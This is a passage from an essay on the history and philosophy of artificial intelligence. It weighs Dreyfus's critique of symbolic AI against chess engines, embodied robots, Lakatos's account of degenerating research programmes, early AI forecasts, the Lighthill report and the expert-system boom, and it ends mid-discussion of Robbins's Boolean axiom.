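In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game of chess at MIT to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt. Papert, who had arranged the game, reports that a newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves with only a phrase from Dreyfus's RAND paper as comment, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. The full sentence supports him. It begins with "Still" and adds that the world championship was only two years away, mocking Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

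Papert thought that this defence left Dreyfus with a dilemma, because Dreyfus had also said in the paper that computers were near the limit of what they could do. If he dismissed Mac Hack because it wasn't a champion, that limit could be a long way off. If he accepted it as significant progress, his way of locating the limit was unreliable. The criticism is fair, because Dreyfus kept using the state of chess programs as evidence. In 1972 he wrote that Mac Hack seemed to have stopped improving, and that this was to be expected given the limitations of digital computers.

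Dreyfus was more interested in how people play differently from the program. Mac Hack once spent fifteen minutes considering 26,000 alternatives, while a person can consider 100 or perhaps 200. Dreyfus inferred that players first "zero in" on a promising part of the board and only then count out moves. He also asked why, if players zero in by rapid unconscious counting, they switch to slow conscious counting halfway through. Simon's theory can explain the switch, since it holds that players find possible moves by recognition and test them by search.

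In 1977 CHESS 4.5, a program from Northwestern University, won the Minnesota Open against strong human players by examining about three million positions per move. Dreyfus responded in 1979 that a program could in principle become world champion, because nothing off the board matters in chess. But he expected that in every field where expertise comes from experience, some experts would keep beating the best programs.

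### Deep Blue and the engines that learn

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Its special chips could examine up to 200 million positions a second. The machine judged each position by adding up thousands of features that engineers had specified with help from grandmasters. Simon's prediction came true thirty years late, and Dreyfus's expectation about experts was wrong for chess.

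Deep Blue's victory is weak evidence about how human skill works. Nobody thinks that Kasparov examined 200 million positions a second, and he still nearly drew the match, so he must have been doing something very different. But the victory does show that explicit rules and fast search can beat the best human players at a skill that takes them years of experience to acquire. In chess, then, it doesn't follow that rules can't match experts just because experts don't use rules. Dreyfus could still say that the inference holds for everyday life, where a programmer can't list everything that might matter.

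Later engines learned what Deep Blue's engineers had written by hand. DeepMind's AlphaZero started in 2017 with only the rules of chess and played 44 million games against itself. A neural network learned to suggest moves and estimate who was winning, and a search procedure tested the suggestions. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then the strongest conventional engine, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network for judging positions.

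A DeepMind team led by Anian Ruoss (2024) then removed the search. They trained a network of 270 million adjustable numbers on positions from ten million games, with Stockfish's evaluation of each possible move. Without looking ahead through possible games, the network reached a blitz rating of 2895, grandmaster level, against people online. Its play was sometimes indecisive when it was winning easily, because it rated several moves as equally good.

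This network comes closer than any earlier program to the expert the brothers described, who sees the move without working it out. It learned from an engine that searches, so slow calculation became a fast response, as it does in ACT-R and Soar, but without being stored as rules. The network shows that a machine can have this kind of skill, but not that human brains acquire it in the same way, since no grandmaster has seen ten million games with an engine's evaluation of every move.

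### From chess to everyday life

Dreyfus needs a link between chess and common sense, and Rousse and Dreyfus supply one by arguing that walking down a crowded street is also a form of expertise. People avoid one another and step off kerbs without calculating, just as an expert cook sees several possible dinners in a full pantry. They also point out that rules for novices rely on skills the novice already has. Driving instructors, for example, don't explain that the things in a mirror are behind the driver, or how to tell a truck from a motorcycle. If this is right, rules work only for someone who already has common sense.

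The Dreyfus brothers built their model of skill around adults who receive instruction. Children don't learn to talk or to keep out of people's way by following a manual, so they have no beginner's rules for experience to replace. This partly helps Hubert Dreyfus's case, because such skills may never have involved rules. But it also means that the evidence from chess supports his view of everyday skill only by analogy. The psychologist Anders Ericsson and the philosopher Barbara Montero doubt the analogy because they think elite performers depend on deliberate attention much more than somebody walking to the shops does.

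Everyday understanding also includes many plain facts, such as that shops close and milk goes sour. The hard cases mix facts and skill. One of Lenat's examples was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Here "it" means the dog, but if the second sentence is "She pressed her nose up against it", "it" means the window. Dreyfus thought readers work this out by imagining how they would feel and how they would get closer to something behind glass. Lenat replied that Cyc needed only a detailed enough description of people feeling and doing such things.

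### Robots without maps

Dreyfus concluded that intelligence needs a body. He pointed out that chairs as we know them would be useless for sitting if our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's. In the 1980s some researchers at MIT, where his old opponents worked, began to build machines based on similar ideas.

Earlier robots followed the symbolic approach. Shakey, which researchers in California worked on between 1968 and 1972, built a model of its surroundings, planned a series of actions and carried them out. It worked only among simple wooden blocks, in rooms with baseboards painted to show where the walls met the floor.

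Rodney Brooks built robots without a central model, using layers that each connected sensors to motors more or less directly. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a higher layer could override a lower one. His student Jonathan Connell built Herbert, a robot that collected empty drink cans from offices. Herbert's hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam between its fingers, and the arm pulled back whenever the hand closed. The program did not record whether Herbert was holding a can, because the robot could always check the hand.

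Philip Agre and David Chapman took a similar approach in software. Their program Pengi played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. A conventional program would have given each block a name and tracked its position. Pengi instead represented things by their role in what it was doing, such as "the block I'm pushing", so the same representation could apply to one block now and a different one later. It responded to the current situation without planning.

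Alonso Vera and Simon (1993) replied that these were symbol systems after all. "The block I'm pushing" stands for a block and lets the program act on it, which is all that Newell and Simon's definition of designation requires. They had a good case about Pengi. But the more readily Simon counted useful internal states as symbols, the less his hypothesis ruled out, and it is hard to see what intelligent machine would refute it.

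Dreyfus was not satisfied either. He noted in 1992 that Agre and Chapman had decided in advance which features of the game could matter, just as earlier AI programmers had. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian* (2007), he made a similar complaint about Brooks, whose robots responded to fixed features of their surroundings and didn't learn from experience. He found more promise in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on how brain activity in rabbits changes as they learn what smells mean. But he thought that a machine would also need something like our bodies, needs and desires to find the same things significant as we do, and he saw little prospect of anyone building such a machine.

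Dreyfus deserves credit for judging his allies by the standard he had applied to Minsky, but his verdict complicates his case against GOFAI. If programs that avoid world models and planning also run into the problem of relevance, symbols can't be its only cause.

### Body, world or company

Haugeland defended a more radical view in his essay *Mind Embodied and Embedded*. He thought it was a mistake to divide an intelligent creature into a mind that thinks and a body that carries out orders, or to draw a sharp line between the creature and its surroundings. Someone who knows the way to San Jose may remember a map, or may just know which road to take and follow it there. In *Body and World*, his 1996 review of Dreyfus's book, he took up Dreyfus's claim that the meaningful things people deal with are the world itself, not a model of it in the brain.

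This fits driving and carpentry well. It is less convincing when what a person is thinking about isn't there. Someone can work out how to get a sofa up the stairs of a house that is still being built, or regret a remark made ten years ago. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio (1994) argued that such cases call for something inside the head to stand in for whatever is absent. The stand-in doesn't have to be a sentence or a symbol.

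When Dreyfus appeared opposite Lenat on television, the programme presented the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, against his claim about bodies. She was blind from birth, used a wheelchair and couldn't use her hands to read braille, but she had acquired plenty of common sense, much of it from books people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she was nothing like a computer, because she was an expert at talking to people, had feelings, and had a body, with an inside and an outside, that other people could move around. He suggested that she learned from books by imagining the situations in them rather than by storing facts.

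In his 1996 review *Embedded or Embodied?*, the sociologist Harry Collins argued that this reply gives up most of what Dreyfus had claimed. If a body like Madeleine's is enough, an individual needs very little body to understand the world. Collins thought that she had learned mainly from immersion in the conversation of people who could see and walk. A society of people with knees like a flamingo's might have no concept of a chair, but one such person who grew up among us could learn what chairs are.

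Collins and colleagues (2006) later found some evidence for how much people can learn through talk. A judge put written questions to two hidden people, one colour-blind and one not, who both answered as if they had normal colour vision. Judges had great difficulty telling them apart. When people without perfect pitch pretended to have it, judges usually caught them. Collins argued that the results differed because colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about colours, while hardly anyone grows up surrounded by people with perfect pitch.

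This makes the body less important, but it doesn't help the case for Cyc, because Lenat's team typed in facts one at a time and nobody could immerse the program in conversations it couldn't follow. The experiment also doesn't show how much of a body is needed, since all the colour-blind participants could see and had handled coloured things all their lives.

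## What a degenerating research programme is

The arguments about common sense and skill give reasons to expect GOFAI to run into trouble. Dreyfus claimed that it had, and that the trouble was worse than the ordinary difficulty of science. He called GOFAI a degenerating research programme, a term he took from Imre Lakatos, a professor of logic in London. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes Lakatos's theory as a radical revision of Karl Popper's test for distinguishing science from non-science. Popper thought that scientists should say in advance which observation would make them give up a theory. In a radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) replied that real scientists keep working on a theory despite observations that conflict with it. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, it was common knowledge that it couldn't properly explain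 the Moon's motion, but his followers carried on.

### Core, belt and plan

Lakatos thought the Newtonians were right to carry on. If one contrary fact were enough to reject a theory, none would survive, because all theories are "born refuted and die refuted". He therefore judged whole research programmes, meaning series of theories that share certain assumptions. The shared assumptions form the hard core, which for Newtonians consisted of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. People working in a programme agree not to blame the core when a prediction fails. They look for the mistake in the protective belt, which contains all the other assumptions they need to predict anything, such as how many planets there are and how much the atmosphere bends light.

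A programme also has what Lakatos called a positive heuristic, a rough plan for developing the belt. (AI researchers use "heuristic" differently, to mean a rule of thumb in a search.) Lakatos describes how Newton started with a single planet, treated as a point, going round a fixed sun. Newton then let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity, added more planets, and replaced the points with balls. He made this last change because no real planet could be infinitely dense, not because of a discrepancy in the data. Scientists with a plan like this can set most anomalies aside for years, because they already know what to work on next.

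### Progress and degeneration

A change to the belt is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts something that earlier knowledge made improbable or even ruled out. Predicting that the next swan will be white like the last one does not count. The change is empirically progressive if some of these new predictions turn out to be right. Lakatos called a series of changes progressive if it was both, and degenerating otherwise.

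Astronomers' attempts to explain the orbits of Uranus and Mercury show the difference. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and changed the belt by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He could calculate where this planet should be, so the change was theoretically progressive. In 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the place and found Neptune, which made the change empirically progressive too. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, closer to the sun. This proposal also predicted something new, but nobody ever found the planet. If someone had then explained Mercury's orbit by an undetectable cloud with exactly the right mass and no other effects, the theory would have fitted the facts perfectly, but the change would have predicted nothing new.

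One failed prediction of a planet didn't make Newtonian astronomy degenerate, because Lakatos wanted every change to predict something new but asked only that some of the predictions succeed now and then. He also counted a programme as degenerating if its changes predicted new facts but were a patchwork not guided by its plan. This is an obvious danger in AI, where a programmer can nearly always make a program work a little better by adding something.

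### What Dreyfus made of it

Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote in 1988 that symbolic AI "appears more and more" to be a perfect example of a degenerating programme, but they didn't define the term. By 1992 Dreyfus had dropped "appears" and supplied a definition, which he attributed to Lakatos. In his account, a degenerating programme starts with great promise and gets impressive results in a limited domain. Researchers extend it and attract followers, until they meet important phenomena that consistently resist their techniques. The programme then stagnates, and they abandon it as soon as a progressive alternative becomes available.

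Some of Lakatos's cases do look like this. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom made fast progress from 1913, then got into difficulties, and wave mechanics replaced it in the mid-1920s. But Lakatos thought the later phase was degenerating because of how physicists dealt with the difficulties. For instance, when Bohr's formula for the light from two-atom molecules turned out to be wrong, they replaced the term *m*² with *m*(*m* + 1) only because it fitted the measurements.

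Dreyfus's definition leaves out the prediction of new facts, which was Lakatos's main test. It refers instead to phenomena that resist the programme's techniques, but Lakatos thought every programme has plenty of those. By his count, physicists knew about the problem with Mercury for 85 years before they treated it as a refutation of Newton. So Dreyfus has to show both that common sense resisted GOFAI for a long time and that researchers responded to the problem in the wrong way.

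Dreyfus also cites the behaviour of researchers. He reports that *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the book that revived neural networks in 1986, had 6,000 orders waiting on the day it went on sale, and that frustrated AI researchers were defecting. Lakatos kept such facts out of the appraisal of a theory, whose value, he said, has nothing to do with its influence on people's minds. But he did expect scientists to drift towards progressive programmes, so a mass defection is some evidence that the programme they left is degenerating, though it is weak evidence because people also follow money and fashion.

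The history of neural networks shows how weak Dreyfus's definition is as a test. In the 1960s perhaps a hundred groups were experimenting with perceptrons. In 1969 Minsky and Papert reported that the machines did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the tasks got harder. Researchers left for symbolic AI, which looked like the progressive alternative. By this definition, neural networks in 1970 were a degenerating programme. Yet Dreyfus and his brother argued that nobody had really refuted the idea and that it was too early to give up on it. They were right, so the same pattern of early success, disappointment and desertion can't settle the case against GOFAI.

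The brothers did see a difference between the two cases. They held that the symbolic approach was failing because it falsely assumed that there must be a theory of every domain, including everyday life. Neural networks don't depend on that assumption. Their argument is against the core of GOFAI, and it would have been no stronger or weaker in 1960, when the programme was thriving.

### GOFAI as a research programme

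Dreyfus roughly identified the core of GOFAI when he described it as a programme based on the assumption that people produce intelligence using facts and rules. But he didn't separate the core from the belt, and without that separation nobody can tell which changes adjusted the belt and which abandoned the core. The table shows one way to separate them, using Haugeland's two claims as the core.

| | Newton's programme | GOFAI |
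|---|---|---|
| Hard core | Three laws of motion and the law of gravitation | Intelligence is reasoning, and reasoning is automatic symbol manipulation |
| Protective belt | The number, masses and positions of the planets; how light travels | Which search methods to use, how much knowledge a program needs, what form it takes, which logic applies |
| Plan | Build ever more realistic models of the solar system | Pick a task that takes intelligence, write down what someone must know to do it, program that, then extend it |
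| A new prediction | An unseen planet at a calculated position | Success on problems the programmers hadn't prepared for, or an unsuspected fact about human thinking |

The plan is close to Newell's description of how AI advances. Researchers take up one task after another, and for each they first write a crude program and then refine it repeatedly.

The last row of the table is the most debatable, because Lakatos was thinking of theories about nature and most of GOFAI's theories took the form of programs. If a program misunderstands a children's story and the programmer adds a rule that fixes it, its success on that story is like the undetectable cloud's success with Mercury. That success counts as a new fact only if the same rule helps with stories the programmer had never seen.

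By this standard, GOFAI's move from heuristics to knowledge began as a progressive change. Newell's table of disputes lists the move as an "apparent paradigm shift", but the core stayed the same. The move also implied that a program with a very simple method of inference could match specialists if it had enough of their rules, which nobody would have expected from the General Problem Solver. MYCIN's meningitis trial confirmed this prediction.

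The opposing argument is that the claim had shrunk. Lakatos required a new theory to explain everything its predecessor had successfully explained, and MYCIN couldn't solve logic problems or puzzles. The General Problem Solver hadn't achieved very much on those, so little was lost, but researchers had stopped aiming at generality. The prediction that mattered for GOFAI, as opposed to symbolic AI, was that enough knowledge would eventually produce common sense. Lenat made this precise when he said how many facts Cyc would need before it started learning mainly by reading. Like Le Verrier's prediction of a second planet, Lenat's was new and definite but did not come true.

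The move from separate rules to frames looks more defensive. Minsky and Schank were responding to a known difficulty with stories, and the theory did not predict which frame or slot the next story would need.

Yet even Dreyfus and Dreyfus called frames a step forward, because a program with expectations no longer takes in its input passively. If people also understand a story about a restaurant by filling in a script, they should sometimes remember reading about steps that the story left out. In 1979 the psychologists Gordon Bower, John Black and Terrence Turner found that they do. This was a modest success, since Frederic Bartlett had described similar distortions of memory in 1932. The result is also better evidence for stored expectations than for symbols, because a neural network like Hopfield's can fill in missing details too.

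Default logic is the hardest of these changes to classify. Researchers designed it to reach conclusions that everyone already accepted, and the story of Fred and the gun showed that the early versions couldn't reliably do even that. Reiter's and Shanahan's later systems also handled cases well beyond Fred's, on clear principles, so they seem more than patches. Lakatos had studied this kind of progress in his earlier work on mathematics, where a counterexample can lead people to improve a conjecture or, less creditably, to redefine their terms so that the counterexample no longer counts. The logicians improved their conjecture, but they didn't show that a program using such a logic would have common sense, which mattered more to GOFAI than a better logic.

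### The charge

None of these changes is a pure case of degeneration, so a fair version of the charge has to be about general intelligence in particular. It can be set out like this:

1. GOFAI was a research programme whose core was that intelligence is reasoning and that reasoning is symbol manipulation.
2. From about 1970, researchers changed its belt mainly to cope with difficulties they had already met, above all with common sense.
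3. As far as general intelligence is concerned, these changes either predicted nothing new or made new predictions that failed.
4. GOFAI was therefore degenerating.
5. Neural networks account for what GOFAI achieved and have led to further discoveries.
6. Researchers therefore had good reason to abandon GOFAI.

The first four steps could be true even if nobody had a better programme, but the last step requires a rival. Lakatos said that degeneration isn't a sufficient reason to eliminate a programme. There must also be a rival that explains the old programme's successes and then goes further.

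Neural networks didn't meet that condition in 1988. Dreyfus and Dreyfus reported that people working on networks still had difficulty with step-by-step problem solving, which was what GOFAI did best. They judged that neither approach was on solid ground yet, and suggested that networks might just be getting "a deserved chance to fail". Four years later, Dreyfus wrote that the arrival of the networks had "completed the degeneration" of GOFAI. Lakatos did allow that one programme's progress can push a rival into decline by discovering new facts, but only if the rival can't explain those facts without patching. Dreyfus would have to name facts that GOFAI couldn't explain in this way, and sales figures aren't facts of that kind.

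In 1996 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed five reviews of Dreyfus's book together with his response. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Degenerating Program?* (Strom and Darden 1996), one of the reviews, took its title from his charge. The question can have different answers for AI and for GOFAI. Dreyfus had accused only GOFAI, and neural networks could make AI as a whole progressive without helping GOFAI. He gave much the same account of the history in a 1998 lecture in Houston.

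### What the verdict can and can't establish

Even if all the premises are true, it doesn't follow that the core of GOFAI is false. Lakatos thought that probably every scientific theory ever proposed is false, and that many succeed anyway. A true theory can also do badly for a time. The kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat as the motion of atoms and molecules, seemed for decades to lag behind a rival that made no claims about atoms. It overtook the rival only in 1905, when it explained the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. A critic in 1890 could have called the kinetic theory degenerating with some justice, but would have been wrong to conclude that atoms don't exist.

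Lakatos admitted that his method needed some further principle to connect progress with truth. Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that GOFAI had reached a dead end and that there was "no reason to think it could ever succeed". Lakatos's standard can support the first claim but not the second, which has to rest on the arguments about common sense and skill.

Lakatos also set no time limit. He thought that a new programme may need decades to get going, that an old one can recover, and that programmes can be judged only in hindsight. Halley's comet, for example, returned as predicted when both Newton and Halley were long dead. Paul Feyerabend, his friend and philosophical opponent, argued that without a time limit the verdict has no force. If it is reasonable to wait ten years for a recovery, it may be just as reasonable to wait another ten, so scientists can never use the standard to decide when to stop.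 Thomas Kuhn similarly demanded criteria that scientists could use at the time.

Lakatos answered that he did supply such criteria. They show which programme is ahead today, but they don't predict the winner or determine what anyone should work on. He thought people could honestly stick with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, provided that its record stayed public. Feyerabend was right that no such verdict could have obliged McCarthy or Lenat to give up in 1988. It could still oblige them to admit how the programme was doing and to say what a recovery would look like, and Lenat, to his credit, did the latter.

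Leniency is easier to justify for new programmes than for old ones. GOFAI was more than thirty years old when the Dreyfus brothers made their charge, and it had received most of the field's money and students for about half of that time. But neural networks were about as old, and they took roughly another quarter of a century to dominate AI.

Newell raised a different worry five years before the brothers made their charge. In his history of the field, he considered describing AI in terms of Kuhn's paradigms or Lakatos's research programmes, but found both units too coarse. AI had had only one or two paradigms and no more than a handful of research programmes, too few to compare or to show any pattern. He still thought a description in Lakatos's terms would be interesting to try.

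This objection only partly answers the charge. Dreyfus wasn't looking for patterns across many programmes, and one programme and one rival are enough for a verdict. But treating a whole field as one programme can hide differences between its branches. In his 1986 reply to the Dreyfus brothers, McCarthy accepted their history as roughly correct but pointed out that it omitted his own work on programs with common sense. A single verdict on GOFAI combines the logicians' progress with the weaker record of frames and scripts.

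The last objection is that AI is largely engineering, and people judge engineers by what they build. A program that schedules trains well is a success whether or not it confirms a theory. Newell noted that AI researchers usually put their theoretical ideas into working systems, and that outsiders often complained the field had no real theory. If the complaint is fair, there are few predictions to score, and "degenerating" may be the wrong word for a field that keeps producing useful machines. This is a good defence of symbolic AI but a weaker one of GOFAI, which was supposed to produce general intelligence. Engineers also predict what their methods will be able to build, and GOFAI's founders made such predictions in public, with dates.

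## The record of symbolic AI against that standard

The most famous of these predictions come from a banquet speech that Simon gave on 14 November 1957 to operations researchers, who use mathematics to help organisations make decisions. Simon and Newell (1958) published the text in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and he predicted four things that would happen within ten years. He also warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints both the forecasts and this warning.

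### The forecasts

The last two rows of the table are later predictions, one by Simon and one by Minsky.

| Forecast | Due | What happened, and by which method |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, using fast search and features that people had chosen |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | In 1996 a program settled an algebra problem from the 1930s by searching for consequences of axioms |
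| A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | In 1997 an audience took a program's imitation of Bach for real Bach; the program recombined fragments of existing pieces |
| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs | 1967 | Computer models of thinking became common from the late 1970s, but most theories never took this form |
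| Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | Programs could do a few specialised tasks, by rules and search |
| AI will be "substantially solved" | 1990s | Programs beat experts in some narrow fields but had no general common sense |

None of Simon and Newell's four forecasts came true on time. The chess forecast came true about thirty years late, through symbolic methods. So did the theorem forecast, if the algebra problem was important enough to count. The music forecast is hard to score because critics disagree about aesthetic value.

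The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at the time that it was "irresponsible" to call machines thinking, learning and creative without explaining the words. Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what people mean when they describe human behaviour (quoted in Gigerenzer and Goldstein, *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*). They were therefore making claims for GOFAI, not just for some useful programs.

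Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original sources and concluded that people often exaggerate the early hype. People usually date Simon's remark that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do" to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but he first made it in 1960. In the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving others face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

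The context doesn't make Simon's technical forecast much less bold. He was applying the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, which says that people will keep the jobs in which machines beat them by the least. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him. In the same way, people could keep many jobs that machines were able to do. The forecast had not come true by 1980 or by 1985.

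Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed a more notorious forecast to him, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. It would be unfair to hold him to that one, because he denied having said it and the article was careless enough to call Alan Turing "Ronald". Not everyone in the field was so confident. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, while 42% thought it would take more than fifty.

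A wrong date is weak evidence against a theory of intelligence, because the theory doesn't determine how long the programming will take. But McCarthy thought some of the forecasts had failed for a deeper reason. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a reply to a British critic of the field, he observed that every so often somebody invents a general scheme, such as the General Problem Solver, and believes that any knowledge or problem-solving ability will fit into it. He said this belief had led to published predictions, which might have come true if the inventors had been right about their scheme, "but regrettably they were mistaken". On this account, the missed dates count against the claim that means-ends analysis was a general method of solving problems. That claim belonged to GOFAI's protective belt, so the core could survive without it.

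After the early 1970s, researchers became more careful about making predictions. Muehlhauser knows of only three published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power instead of relying on a theory of intelligence. This caution was prudent, but a programme can't be progressive about general intelligence if its researchers won't predict what it should achieve next. Lenat's figure for Cyc was a rare exception.

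### Lighthill's report

By 1971 Britain's main centres of AI research, Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted expensive American computers. The Science Research Council, which would have had to pay for them, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and four replies to it.

Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose. Advanced automation aimed to build useful machines, and a second category used computers to study the brain and nervous system. A "bridge" category between them, which he called building robots, covered any device or program that mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job, so SHRDLU counted as a robot. He found respectable progress in automation and brain studies but very little in the bridge category. Without a bridge between the other two, he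 saw no reason to treat AI as a single subject.

Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion. Researchers had hoped to prove theorems by applying general procedures to axioms, but the number of cases grew so fast that it cancelled the benefit of better computers. The programs that worked contained a great deal of human knowledge about one subject. Dendral, for example, could infer a molecule's structure from the masses of its fragments because its designers had studied in detail how structure affects those masses. Chess programs owed their modest strength to formulas people had written for scoring positions. He concluded that the intelligence in such programs was human and that the computer contributed speed. A general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote as ever".

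This argument is close to the charge of degeneration that the Dreyfus brothers made fifteen years later. If every success depends on a fresh supply of human knowledge, success in chemistry gives little reason to expect success at understanding stories. Lighthill admired SHRDLU but thought it confirmed his view, because Winograd had needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming just to make it hold a slow conversation about a table top.

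McCarthy answered that Lighthill's categories left out AI's own subject, which is how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver is an animal, a person or a machine. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, similarly said that the B in "category B", Lighthill's label for the bridge, should stand for basic research. McCarthy also pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to control it. Lighthill had praised automatic landing systems for aeroplanes, which conventional engineers had built without AI. McCarthy replied that those systems had radio signals and a clear runway, and that a plane would need AI if it had to find a dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows.

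These replies are a better defence of the subject than of its results, as McCarthy acknowledged. He called AI research "only moderately successful" and said much of it suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something no computer has done before and publishes a paper about it without identifying the mechanism that made it possible. Such a paper doesn't add to the theory, so a long list of working programs doesn't show that a research programme is progressive.

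The survey was less independent than it seemed. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and that throughout his career he believed the best research stays close to practical problems, so he was unlikely to favour the bridge. He spent 39 working days on the survey, and his map of the field closely resembled one drawn some years before by Donald Michie, the head of AI at Edinburgh and one of his main targets. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, describes Edinburgh's researchers as already quarrelling over administration and access to computers. One of them, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, took Lighthill's side. Longuet-Higgins valued AI as a tool for understanding the mind, and in his reply he coined the term "cognitive science" for that work.

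None of this refutes Lighthill's argument, but it means the argument's quality wasn't the only reason for the consequences. Funding for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up, and the field didn't get another major programme there until the 1980s. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA also cut its support, though historians disagree about how much the cuts mattered. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up.

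Lighthill's predictions have a mixed record. He reported a general view that no highly general system able to learn from a large store of knowledge would appear in the twentieth century, and no such system did, symbolic or otherwise. But he also wrote that recognising handwritten characters looked completely out of reach, and by the late 1990s neural networks trained on examples were reading millions of bank cheques a day.

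### The expert-system boom

Companies that sold expert systems in the 1980s accepted Lighthill's point about detailed knowledge and made money from it. Their best-known success was XCON, originally called R1, which checked customers' orders for VAX computers and worked out how to fit the parts together. The manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), had failed to write a conventional program for this task, but John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who called GOFAI a myth) succeeded with production rules like MYCIN's. Unlike MYCIN, XCON reasoned forwards from the order to a finished design.

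According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC about $25 million a year. Russell and Norvig put the saving at $40 million. Other companies followed, and by 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. Russell and Norvig estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

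XCON also became a well-known example of how hard such programs were to maintain. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language designed to make changes easier.

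The effect of a rule depends on what other rules have already done, so adding one may mean changing others, though in theory this should be unnecessary. Suppose one rule puts a disk controller in the first free slot, and a programmer adds another that reserves this slot for a new memory board. The new rule works only if it fires first, but that may disrupt some other rule that relied on the controller being there.

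A lot of this work was unavoidable, because DEC kept bringing out new products and any program that described them would have needed updating. But each change became harder as the rules accumulated, which does count against the method and is much as Dreyfus predicted for Cyc.

The boom ended soon afterwards, but the commercial collapse is poor evidence that the technology had failed. The market for LISP machines, expensive computers designed to run AI programs, collapsed in 1987, partly because cheaper general-purpose workstations had caught up with them. In a 1995 follow-up study of early commercial expert systems, the business researcher T. Grandon Gill found that only about a third were still thriving in 1992, but that technical or economic failure didn't explain why companies had dropped the rest. More often, users had resisted them, their developers had left or the company's priorities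 had changed. Zhang (2023), in *A Historical Interaction Between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, adds that people began to avoid the term "expert system" and that many such programs became "rule engines", which firms use to automate routine decisions.

Minsky and Schank made a more damaging complaint while business was still booming. *Fortune* reported in 1984 that they thought the new systems relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques, which had become practical because computers were cheaper. If they were right, the boom proved that old ideas could make money, but not that the research programme was producing new ones. In the same year, Drew McDermott warned at a panel discussion that excessive expectations could end in an "AI Winter".

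### The Fifth Generation

In 1981 Japan announced a more ambitious effort, the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Its engineers chose logic as the machines' basic language and set out to run many inferences in parallel. They aimed for between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, at least a thousand times as many as existing computers could manage. They hoped this power would let them write programs that could converse and translate.

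Other countries took this as a threat. American companies founded the consortium where Lenat built Cyc, and Britain restored much of the funding it had cut after Lighthill's survey. By 1992 Japan had spent more than $400 million. The engineers had built working parallel machines that reached roughly the bottom of the planned range, but the machines still couldn't hold a conversation, and ordinary processors had improved so much that few customers wanted special ones.

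The project partly succeeded as engineering but went badly as a test of GOFAI, because much faster inference brought machines no closer to holding a conversation. Like Cyc, it supplied a large quantity of something researchers believed was missing, but did not produce general intelligence.

In 1991 Lenat remarked that most AI research was stalled. He thought other researchers had avoided the hard work of writing down common sense, and that Cyc would get the field moving again. He had a project to promote, but he believed in the core of GOFAI and still agreed with Dreyfus about the state of nearly everything built on it.

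### Proofs, puzzles and spacecraft

Lighthill had singled out theorem proving as an area where the combinatorial explosion had defeated researchers, but symbolic methods went on to do very well there. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins proposed a short set of axioms for Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". If *x* + *y* means "*x* or *y*" and *n*(*x*) means "not *x*", his main axiom is

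*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*

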